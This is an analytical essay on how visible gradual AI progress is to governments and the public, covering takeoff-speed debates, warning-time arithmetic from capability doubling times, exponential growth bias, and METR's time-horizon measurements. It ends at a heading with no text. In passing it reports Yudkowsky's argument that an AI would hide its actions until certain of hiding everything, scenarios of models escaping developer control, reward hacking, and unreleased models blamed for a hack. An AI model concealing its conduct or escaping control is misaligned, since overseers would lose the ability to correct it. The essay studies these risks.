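# How visible gradual AI progress is to governments and the public before a crisis

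## What gradual growth means and who would have to notice it

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved mostly in small steps for more than a decade. Developers add computing power and refine their methods, and each new system does somewhat more than the last. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, recalled that leaders of AI companies have long forecast that the technology will one day surpass human thinking in almost every field. Some researchers doubt that anyone could control such machines. Gradual progress may make this danger easier to see coming, but it is unclear whether the people and governments able to steer, slow or stop AI development would notice in time to do so.

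A few companies, known as frontier developers, do most of the work on the most capable general-purpose AI models (a model is a trained AI system). They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes frontier models as the largest and most powerful AI systems. A law needs a more precise definition, so lawmakers chose a threshold based on computing power. California's SB 53, a 2025 transparency law, covers models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

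Computing power is a convenient marker because it is expensive and physical. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, an essay about artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most mental work), argues that AI development needs so much computing power that others can see who is doing it, though perhaps not forever. But computing power is an input, and an official cannot tell from a count of operations what the finished model can do. Somebody has to test the model. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models. Some researchers also estimate a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete. Scaling laws connect computing power to capability through statistical regularities that predict how one rises with the other. According to *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026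 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, these laws have over a decade of evidence behind them.

By December 2026 AI writes most of the code at the major AI companies, and an Anthropic mathematician has used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models that are far more powerful than their public ones. Mills reported that these models have still not overtaken humans in virtually every field.

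### Smooth, fast and hidden

The period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it is called "takeoff". In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. According to a summary by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the course of AI, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a catalogue of the word's many meanings, reports that Bostrom thought a slow takeoff would give governments and other institutions time to react.

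Much of the confusion in this debate comes from failing to distinguish the shape of progress, its speed, and how much of it outsiders can see.

The shape of progress is how smooth or jumpy it is. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by extending the past trend and counting how many years of ordinary progress the new advance was worth. If a test score had risen two points a year and a new system then added twenty at once, that would be a ten-year jump. AI Impacts found no argument that persuaded it that a large jump is more likely in AI than in technology generally, where such jumps are very rare, but it treats the question as open. Extending a trend takes judgment, and it can mislead even when the history is orderly. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* gives the example that anyone who had extended the technological progress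 of the eighteenth century would have badly underestimated the nineteenth. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, proposes an ongoing check instead. As long as simple scaling models keep predicting performance, AI remains in the continuous regime, and abrupt failures of prediction across several domains would be a reason to think it had left that regime.

A textbook chapter from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, distinguishes the speed of a takeoff from its continuity, since a fast takeoff can be continuous and a slow one can come in sudden jumps. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, an essay about the researcher Tom Davidson's model of AI progress, compares fast, continuous progress to Mount Everest, whose slopes are gradual and continuous but still very steep. Davidson estimated that about three years would pass between AI able to do 20% of jobs and AI able to do all of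 them. That growth would be gradual, in the sense of many small steps along a smooth curve, but it would take less time than one term of most parliaments.

How visible AI progress is depends on who is observing it. Suppose capability inside a company rises a little every week, and the company releases a model twice a year. Its engineers see steady improvement, while its customers see two jumps a year. If the company stops releasing its best models, customers see no improvement even though progress continues internally at the same rate. This could happen, because Mills found that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have been debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Progress can therefore be gradual, in the sense of smooth, and still be fast and hidden from people outside the company.

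Outsiders can also misread what they do see. In an earlier essay, Amodei described public opinion as swinging every few months between believing that AI had stalled and being excited about some breakthrough, while the underlying capability climbed steadily. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended that essay more for its remedies than its warnings.

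### Christiano and Yudkowsky on what comes before the end

The best-known argument about whether AI takeoff will be slow or fast is between two people who both take the danger seriously. One of them, Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend), wanted a definition that outsiders could check against economic statistics. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) defines a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. Any other path to a one-year doubling is fast.

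An economy that doubles in eight years grows about 9% a year. Doubling in four years takes about 19% a year, in two years about 41%, and in one year 100%. At 3% a year, Christiano's starting point, doubling takes roughly 23 years. A "slow" takeoff therefore means that the world economy grows several times faster than it does now, and faster still within a few years. Christiano claimed that in a slow takeoff, AI has a larger effect on the world, sooner.

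The definition is also easier to satisfy than it sounds. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* considers a case where AI can substitute perfectly for human workers and AI output triples every year. If human output stays fixed at 1, the calculation is as follows.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| −3 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% |
| −2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
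| −1 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| +1 | 3 | 4 | 100% |

Total output very nearly doubles between year −4 and year 0, and a little ordinary growth in human output completes the doubling. Total output doubles again in the next year. This is a slow takeoff by Christiano's test. But an economist watching the totals would see an extra 2% in the first year, which could be mistaken for a good year, and would see clearly abnormal growth only in the second or third.

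Christiano argued for expecting a slow takeoff because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. He argued that a slightly worse version of an incredibly powerful AI would still be powerful enough to transform the economy. Human evolution is the obvious counterexample, since chimpanzees have brains much like ours but have never developed advanced technology. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting for that kind of usefulness, whereas companies will try to make AI useful at every stage, and qualities that people work to improve tend to improve steadily.

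Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), went through this essay almost line by line with Christiano in September 2021, and MIRI (2021) published the transcript that November. Yudkowsky mainly expected the economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until the day when "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". On this view, there would be no year of spectacular growth for anyone to notice beforehand.

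Yudkowsky accepted that there will be precursors. An hour before the first nuclear reactor went critical, there was an almost critical reactor that produced little power. He objected to the inference that 95% of the technology brings a good share of the impact. Part of the reason is that impact also depends on thresholds in the rest of the world. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little if trials and approvals take up the rest of the time. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing would have reason to do nothing suspicious, while one certain of hiding everything could act, so a small gain in ability might completely change its behaviour. Yudkowsky also thought that AI able to improve its own design could cover the last stretch very quickly. He disagreed with Christiano about the chimpanzee case, reading it as evidence that a small change in design can open up many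 abilities at once.

Neither argument is conclusive. Christiano's depends on intermediate systems being adopted across the economy before much better ones arrive, and Yudkowsky was right that laws, habits and bureaucracy can delay adoption. But most of Yudkowsky's examples show only that progress can outrun its visible effects, not that it will, and an early system can alarm people before it is widely used. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that a single model, Claude Mythos Preview, had upended cybersecurity worldwide and made the power of AI undeniable. This is the kind of conspicuous precursor Christiano's view would lead us to expect, though it appeared in computer security rather than in the growth figures he chose as a measure.

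The dispute over takeoff speed affects how much warning governments can expect. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that in a slow takeoff, it becomes obvious that something enormous is happening before the situation is desperate, which leaves time to prepare. In a fast takeoff, the risks may never look more obvious than they do now. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* concludes that building up governments' capacity to respond is worth more if takeoff is slow. On Christiano's view, ordinary growth this year suggests that the most dangerous systems are still some years away. Yudkowsky's view doesn't let an official infer this, because growth would also look ordinary in the final year before those systems arrive.

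Yudkowsky also thought that, even if Christiano is right about the curve, people might see the danger plainly and still respond badly. The Covid pandemic came in fairly predictable waves, but according to Yudkowsky, regulators kept to their leisurely pace. In the same discussions, according to MIRI's summary, he predicted that governments would neither prepare for the effects of AI nor deal with them competently.

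### The observers and the path of a signal

The groups that might notice gradual AI progress differ in how much of it they can see. Company staff are the closest, because they work with the internal models every day. Mills drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the arguments inside Anthropic and OpenAI, some of whom want their employers to stop training new models altogether. Outside evaluators, who test models for a living or on behalf of a government, depend largely on the access that developers give them. Investors watch revenue and spending on data centres, and they have a financial incentive to be right, but they are looking for profit.

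Officials often have to work from other people's summaries. The nations at the 2023 AI summit in Bletchley, England, commissioned the most ambitious of these, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). More than 100 experts contributed, and 29 nations, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated an adviser. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which capabilities advance quickly but evidence about their risks comes in slowly. Legislators can compel companies to disclose what they know, or forbid a release, but AI is only one of many subjects that need their time. Voters see the public products and the news. They see the least of the most advanced AI, but in a democracy they have a good deal of influence over whether legislators address it.

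An engineer who knows exactly what a new model can do may have no power over rival companies, while a legislature that could make rules for every company in its territory may not know the model exists.

A sign of danger has to pass through five steps to get from the engineer to the legislature: capability, measurement, disclosure, attention and decision. A model acquires an ability. Somebody runs a test that reveals it, which may happen weeks later or not at all. The result leaves the company. People with influence hear of it, believe it and think it matters. Then someone with authority acts. Delays at each step add up while the capability keeps growing, and a failure at any step can keep the sign from reaching the legislature.

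Governments and the public can miss gradual progress because it is secret, but also because they aren't paying attention. Amodei describes inattention in the years before 2026. People in the industry could see where the technology was heading, while policymakers who looked at the AI of the day saw something closer to a consumer app or a cryptocurrency. Amodei also concedes that nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so even a willing government would have struggled to write good laws. This account is not neutral, because Amodei was promoting Anthropic's own legislative proposals and a company that sells AI has reasons to stress how powerful it is. Still, it describes signs of progress that were partly public and that most people who saw them did not act on. Amodei judged the policy response of mid-2026 to be at least a year behind the technology.

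California shows how long the last step can take even when legislators are paying attention. The legislature passed its first frontier-model bill, SB 1047, in the 2024 session, but the governor vetoed it. A working group reported in June 2025, and the much narrower SB 53 followed that September. SB 53 mostly improves an earlier step in the chain. According to the legislation tracker BillTrack50, it requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state.

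Signals do not always go through the steps in order. An employee can talk to a journalist before any formal disclosure, and an accident can make a capability front-page news before anyone has measured it.

### What counts as a crisis

The crises at issue range from serious incidents to irreversible disasters. The hack of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, is at the lower end. Mills reported that unreleased AI models were responsible. Companies and governments can investigate an event like that and change their rules. SB 53 covers more severe disasters. The law's text, in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines catastrophic risk in terms of risks that are "foreseeable and material", and the dangers it covers include help with making weapons, cyberattacks and a model escaping its developer's control. Amodei makes a similar distinction between AI that resembles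 aircraft, which can kill many people if someone builds or operates them badly, and AI that resembles weapons-grade nuclear material, which threatens humanity as a whole.

The most extreme case is an irreversible loss of control, after which governments could no longer restrain AI development or the systems it had produced. The point of no return is the moment this happens, and a government might pass it months before any visible harm.

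Whether a warning came "before the crisis" depends on which of these crises is meant. The Hugging Face hack was a crisis for the people it hit, but for everyone else it was early evidence about something worse. Governments would get no second attempt after an irreversible loss of control, so anything they learn about it in time has to come from tests, forecasts and smaller accidents.

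## How much warning a steady doubling gives, and why people underestimate it

The warning time is how long people have between noticing a sign of danger and the danger arriving. If AI capability doubles at a steady pace, anyone can calculate the warning time from how capable AI is when people notice the sign, how capable it must be to be dangerous, and how long each doubling takes.

### Calculating the warning time

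Let C0 be capability at the start and d the doubling time. After a time t, capability is

C(t) = C0 · 2^(t/d)

Suppose people notice AI when it reaches level A, and it becomes dangerous at level K. It reaches A after d · log2(A/C0) and K after d · log2(K/C0). Subtracting the first from the second gives

warning time = d · log2(K/A)

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the two levels, and each doubling takes d. C0 cancels, so it doesn't matter where the curve began.

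Suppose governments take notice when AI can do tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, and the danger begins when it can do tasks that take a month, or 167 working hours. The longer task is about 21 times the length of the shorter one, which is 4.4 doublings. If AI's time horizon doubles every seven months, an older estimate of the trend, the warning lasts 31 months. With a more recent estimate of 3.6 months, it lasts 16. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, an essay on the evidence for rapid progress, cites a still faster doubling time of three months from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, which would shorten the warning to 13 months.

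The month-long task is an illustration, because nobody knows at what level AI becomes dangerous. But mistakes about that level, or about the level at which people notice, matter less than one might expect. If AI becomes dangerous at half the level people assumed, they lose one doubling of warning. If they notice at one hour instead of eight, they gain three doublings, or 21 months at the slower pace and 11 at the faster. A mistake about the doubling time matters more, because the total warning time is proportional to it.

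Governments also can't use all of this time. Suppose evaluators need two months to measure a new ability, the developer takes another four to disclose the result, and a legislature needs twelve to pass a law, for a total delay of 18 months. The first two figures are invented, and the third is roughly the time California took to get from its vetoed bill to SB 53.

| Doubling time | Warning time | Left after 18 months of delays | Capability after six months, as a multiple |
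|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 31 months | 13 months | 1.8 |
| 3.6 months | 16 months | none (law is 2 months late) | 3.2 |
| 3 months | 13 months | none (law is 5 months late) | 4 |

If AI's doubling time falls from seven months to 3.6, governments get about half as much warning, but legislatures still take just as long to act. A legislative process that would have finished a year before the danger arrived could now finish after it.

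The last column shows how far old information understates capability. If capability doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(s/d) in s months. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, information that is six months old therefore understates capability by a factor of 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2. When an official reads that AI can do eight-hour tasks, in a document based on tests from six months earlier, AI can already do tasks of about 25 hours. This is the same delay as before, expressed in capability instead of months, so it would be wrong to count it twice.

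Annual reports fall further behind. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) converts a seven-month doubling time into growth of more than 200% a year, which means capability more than triples. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, capability grows tenfold in a year, so a yearly report that was up to date when published would understate capability by a factor of ten just before the next one appeared. Readers can correct for this only if the report gives the date of its tests and an estimate of the doubling time.

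### When the doubling time changes

The doubling time may shrink, partly because AI systems can speed up the research that produces better AI systems. Suppose the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 20% less time than the last. The 4.4 doublings then take about 22 months instead of 31. After 18 months of delays, officials have about four months left, not the 13 they would have planned for using a doubling time measured from past data.

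If every doubling takes 20% less time than the last, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into 35 months. That is impossible in practice, so the pattern would have to break at some point. Until then, learning that the danger lay at a much higher level than expected would give a government very little extra time.

Progress could also slow down. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data and found that its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, had already passed. If that were right, the warning would last longer, and AI might never reach the dangerous level. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, replied in *empiricists vs extrapolators* that OpenAI and Anthropic released new models the day the paper came out, and that these continued the exponential trend.

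Later results also count against the S-curve. A standard S-curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point, so once past that point it has less than one doubling left. On 20 April 2026 the best model had a time horizon of 1.5 hours at an 80% success rate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On 8 May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, more than double the earlier figure. Ge and colleagues said they were not offering a rigorous forecast and mainly wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are. That more modest point still holds, since the early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential. The warning-time formula applies as long as the doubling continues, but it can't be used to predict when the doubling will stop.

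### Smooth growth with sudden effects

Steady exponential growth can still take people by surprise. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares it to bacteria that double every hour in a dish. Nobody can see the colony for a day or two, but once it is visible, it covers the dish within hours. If it becomes visible when it covers a thousandth of the dish, for example, it needs about ten more doublings, which take about ten hours. The bacteria double at the same rate throughout, and the warning is short because people notice them so late.

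A different problem is that a small change in a cause can make an enormous difference to its effect, as in a nuclear chain reaction. Each neutron in a lump of uranium produces, on average, a certain number of new ones, and adding uranium raises that average smoothly. The reaction dies out if the average is below one and keeps growing if it is above one. If there are a million neutrons at the start and the average is 0.99, about 43 are left after a thousand generations. If the average is 1.01, there are about 21 billion, though someone watching only the average would have seen it rise by 2%.

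Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that intelligence has thresholds like this. They note that human brains are only three or four times larger than chimpanzee brains, and that our ancestors' brains grew gradually. They suggest that AI might cross a threshold when developers fix some missing ability, such as long-term memory, or when AI systems become able to build better AI systems. They say they don't know whether either would be enough, or how far away any threshold is. They also say the human thresholds may not apply to AI, because AI systems had some knowledge of language and science from the start.

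The comparison therefore doesn't show that AI will have a sudden effect of this kind, but it does expose a weakness in the worked example, which assumed that the danger begins at a known time horizon. If the danger depends on an ability that tests of task length don't capture, officials could measure the doubling time perfectly and still not know how much warning they had. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* concludes that waiting until AI is slightly better than people at every mental task would leave very little time, if any.

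### How people extend an exponential series

The calculation also assumes that people who see the early part of a curve will extend it correctly, but they usually underestimate exponential growth. Psychologists have studied this tendency, which they call "exponential growth bias", since the 1970s.

In the classic 1975 experiment, Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people the beginning of an exponential series, as numbers or as a graph, and asked them to continue it by intuition. Readers can try a series from *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977). An index stands at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years. What will it be five years later if nothing interrupts the trend? The answer is 22,026.

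Wagenaar and Sagaria found that a simple model described people's answers well. If a series multiplies by e^b at each step, people extend it as though it multiplied by α·e^(βb). Someone who made no error would have α and β equal to 1. For most people, β was about 0.2 when they saw numbers and only 0.04 when they saw a graph. α varied between individuals, but Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, put it at 1 or slightly above. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, a person would expect the index to reach about 400.

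A β of 0.2 makes the doubling time seem five times longer than it is (again taking α as 1). A person with this bias who watched something double every seven months would extend it as if each doubling took 35 months. They would expect the 4.4 doublings in the example to take almost 13 years, when they would actually take 31 months. People with a higher α would do somewhat better, but the error is still very large, and as the title of the 1978 paper indicates, seeing more of the series doesn't correct it.

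These were artificial tasks, and people might do better with their own money. Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, looked for the bias in American household surveys. Respondents imagined buying $1,000 worth of goods and paying in 12 monthly instalments, then estimated the total they would repay and the interest rate this implied. Somebody who says $1,200 might naturally answer 20%. But the buyer pays off part of the debt every month, so they owe only a little over half of the $1,000 on average, and the true annual rate is about 35%.

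About 98% of respondents gave a rate that was too low. An earlier working paper by the same economists, *Fuzzy Math and Red Ink*, used the 1983 survey and found that fewer than 1% of answers were exactly right. Households with larger errors borrowed more and saved less, even after Stango and Zinman allowed for income and other characteristics.

However, the loan question may not measure exponential growth bias. McKenzie and Liersch (2011), in *Misunderstanding Savings Growth*, objected that people might forget that the debt shrinks each month, which is a different mistake. They tested the bias more directly by asking 99 students how much money they would have if they saved $400 a month for 40 years at 10% interest. Half had to guess, and half had to use a calculator or pencil and paper. The median guess was $223,000 and the median calculated answer was $211,200, both about $2.2 million too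 low.

Most of the students with calculators added up the deposits and then added 10% once, as if 40 years of interest were a single payment. Yet all of them believed they would have done worse without a calculator. The calculators did the arithmetic correctly, but the students had entered the wrong sum. Officials with good data on AI could make the same kind of error.

### What corrected the error

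The pandemic let researchers study the bias during real exponential growth. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies with Americans from the second half of March 2020, when US cases were doubling about every three days.

In the first study, participants estimated the number of cases on each of the previous five days. Their average answers formed almost a straight line. They overestimated the number for the first three days and underestimated it for the last two, so they underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7%. People who make this error can think a problem is larger than it is and still be unprepared for what comes next. Conservatives made a larger error than liberals, a difference Lammers and colleagues linked to President Trump's public remarks about the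 virus.

In the second study, half of the participants received a short instruction explaining that many people wrongly imagine cases rising at a constant pace, and that the number was doubling every three days. These participants produced a more accurate curve and expressed more support for social distancing. The control group received neither the explanation nor the doubling time, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

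The third study better isolated what helps. All participants learned the current number of cases and the three-day doubling time, then estimated the number of cases 15 days later. One group estimated it directly, while the other worked towards it in five three-day steps, each covering one doubling. The second group's final estimates were 173% higher, and that group was more willing to support distancing and a lockdown. A statistical test indicated that the higher estimates accounted for the added support. The researchers measured opinions immediately afterwards, so the study doesn't show whether the effect lasted or changed anybody's behaviour.

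In the same month, Schonger and Sele (2020) tested different ways of asking the question in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*. They told 459 students at Swiss universities, none studying science or engineering, about a country with 974 infections. They told some students that cases grew by 26% a day and others that cases doubled every three days, which is the same rate. Some students then estimated the number of cases after 30 days (the correct answer is about a million), and the rest estimated how long the country would take to reach a million.

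| Information given | Median answer: cases after 30 days (correct: about 1,000,000) | Median answer: days until 1,000,000 cases (correct: 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Cases grow 26% a day | 15,000 | 30 |
| Cases double every 3 days | 256,000 | 30 |

The median student was badly wrong about the number of cases and exactly right about the time. Individual answers about time varied, but only 21% of students given the doubling time expected the millionth case later than it would come, against 42% of those given the daily growth rate. Students also judged the benefit of slowing the disease more accurately in time than in cases. When Schonger and Sele asked how much time the country would gain if cases doubled every eight days instead of every three, the median answer from students given the doubling times was 50 days, which is correct. When they asked how many cases this would avoid within a month, the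 median answer was 82,000, and the correct answer was about 984,000.

The warning-time formula gives the time until a threshold and works in doublings, which is the sort of problem these students handled well. It is probably more useful to tell a minister that AI capability doubles every seven months and is 31 months from a particular level than to say it will be 21 times greater in 31 months. Pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capability advances, is probably also better explained in months of warning. If developers slowed the doubling time from 3.6 months to seven, the warning in the example would grow by 15 months.

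Knowing about the bias did not prevent it. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, found that among the students who saw the daily growth rate when estimating case numbers, 83% thought most other participants would guess too low, and 90% guessed too low themselves. A minister who has heard that people underestimate exponentials may therefore still underestimate them. Changing the task helped most, either by splitting it into doublings or by asking about time.

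### Officials in early 2020

In March 2020, governments had to deal publicly with exponential growth. Known infections in the United States rose from a few dozen to 200,000 that month, roughly twelve doublings, though wider testing accounts for part of the increase. With cases doubling every three days, waiting a week meant five times as many cases. The official count also lagged behind infections, because people fall ill and get a test result some time after they catch the virus.

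Many leaders reacted slowly. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, a plan for a research review, noted that even heads of state failed to respond to the early spread or played it down. Lammers and colleagues mentioned Trump and President Bolsonaro of Brazil, who both opposed social distancing. They thought Trump had focused on the low number of early cases without seeing how quickly it could multiply. *Is my visualization better than yours?*, a study of how people read graphs of exponential growth, said that both officials and the public had misjudged the danger.

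However, the experiments tested students and online volunteers, not heads of state. A leader who understood the curve might still have played it down to avoid alarm or protect the economy. Slow reactions in 2020 could reflect exponential growth bias, but they could also reflect caution about lockdowns or fear of voters.

The pandemic also differs from AI progress in ways that could make AI easier to handle. The virus went through ten doublings in a month, while AI's time horizon takes three years to double ten times at the faster pace and almost six at the slower one. That is long enough for a legislature to hold hearings and change its mind. People also use AI directly, whereas early in the pandemic most people had never met anyone with the disease.

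Other differences make AI harder to prepare for than Covid. Every new infection was the same kind of harm as the last, so a forecast of cases was also a forecast of illness. A longer time horizon doesn't bring a fixed amount of harm, and most of its early effects are useful. People who like what an AI product does for them may take its good behaviour as evidence that the next ten doublings will be harmless. Governments could also watch the virus fill hospitals in other countries first, while the most advanced AI is inside a few companies. And many governments were unprepared for Covid despite earlier scares such as swine flu and Ebola, so smaller warnings don't guarantee a quick response.

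### Does the bias apply to AI?

The experiments dealt with number series, savings and infections, so applying their findings to AI is an inference. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* suggests that AI "may be another example" of people failing to understand exponentials, and the Foundation for American Innovation describes repeated underestimates of AI as "exponential blindness". Both claims are plausible, but neither is an experimental result. Specialists can also underestimate AI progress. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), a METR researcher found within weeks that forecasts for the whole year looked too low.

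The closest thing to direct evidence is a survey the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2026. Respondents predicted when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records), 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. When the survey began, the best model could complete 1.5-hour tasks with that success rate, so AI needed 2.4 more doublings to reach eight hours. Even at seven months per doubling, it would get there in autumn 2027. All three groups expected slower progress than the trend implied, and the public expected it to be much slower.

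Exponential growth bias would produce a gap like this, but it can't easily explain all of it. In the same survey, the public's median forecast for the time horizon at the end of 2026 was 3 hours, close to the experts' 3.4. A straight line from 1.5 hours in April to 3 hours in December would reach eight hours in spring 2029, eight years before the public's answer. Many respondents may have expected progress to stall, or had little idea what the question meant, and teaching them about doubling wouldn't fix either problem.

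## Measuring capability from outside the companies

The doubling times in these calculations come from METR, which plots the time horizon of each leading model against its release date. This chart is probably the best-known evidence that AI capability is growing exponentially. Officials who want to use it need to know how METR makes it and how far to trust it.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

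METR first finds out how long each task takes people. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to complete tasks from those fields as quickly as they can. Each task is self-contained, and a computer can check the result. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. If one expert takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

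METR then gives the tasks to an AI model running inside a scaffold, a program that provides tools and lets the model take many steps in a row. Staff adjust the scaffold using a small set of practice tasks, then run the model six times on each task in a larger set, about a thousand runs in all. They also look for reward hacking, in which a model gets a passing score without properly doing the task. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

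Models usually succeed on short tasks and fail on long ones. METR describes the decline with a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from 1 towards 0:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · (log2 h − log2 t)))

Here t is the time a task takes people and p(t) is the predicted chance that the model completes it. METR chooses the values of h and β that best fit the results. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 16 hours and β is 0.6, for example, the model has a 92% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 23% chance of completing a 64-hour one. Its 80% time horizon is h · 2^(−1.39/β), or a little over three hours.

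Finally, METR draws a straight line through the values of log2 h, plotted against release date. The slope is the number of doublings per day, and one divided by the slope is the doubling time.

The time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an AI can work alone. AI typically finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than people. A 50% success rate also doesn't mean that the AI has an even chance of success on every task. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

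The 80% time horizon is less reliable because a curve with two parameters can't fit both ends of the data separately. METR (2026) acknowledged that if a model gets better at very long tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter, and the model's 80% time horizon can fall even if it hasn't become worse at any task.

### From seven months to three

METR's first results, published in March 2025, showed that the time horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, added 73 tasks and removed 15, for a total of 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on the new set.

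| Models included | Doubling time with the 2025 tasks | Doubling time with the January 2026 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (using the old estimates for models before 2023) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The new tasks cut METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. For the 4.4 doublings in the earlier example, this reduces the warning from 24 months to 19, even though no AI system had changed. The trend became steeper because METR's estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose. The estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and it has no rigid rule for selecting them.

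The choice of starting year matters even more, because counting from 2019 gives a doubling time more than twice as long as counting from 2024. There is a good argument for the later date. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that several measures of capability began rising faster at about the time developers released the first reasoning models in 2024, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI cautioned that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

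### How the tests ran out

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and by early 2026 it had few left. METR (2026) noted in its February progress report that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. Even in the larger January set, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest.

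The results soon became very uncertain. In March, Planned Obsolescence reported a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That month, METR (2026) warned that its results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis. It had just corrected a mistake in its statistical model, and the correction lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones. In April, Lee (2026) suggested in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart might soon be obsolete.

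In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, with a 50% time horizon of "at least" 16 hours and an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. It also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The top of the interval is 2.7 doublings above the bottom, so at 3.6 months per doubling, the uncertainty about this one model was equivalent to almost ten months of progress.

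A test is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer tells them apart. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, pointed out that tests fail to separate models at both ends of the scale, because bad and extremely bad models all score 0% and good and extremely good ones all score 100%. Researchers can compare models only in the middle range, and models now pass through it very quickly. On a logistic curve, the information a single run gives about a model's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, so a task with a 95% success rate is only about a fifth as informative as one with a 50% success rate.

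Saturation can therefore make it impossible to rule out a dangerous ability. Developers had a similar problem in 2025, when they could not tell from their tests whether new models would help someone make biological or other weapons. According to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind released models with extra protections as a precaution.

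Evaluators can respond to saturation by writing longer tasks, but these are expensive. To time three experts on each of 30 month-long tasks, METR would have to pay for about 15,000 hours of skilled work, more than seven years for one person. Even if all the experts worked at once, they would need a month. If AI's time horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would grow by about a fifth in that time.

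### The November 2026 update

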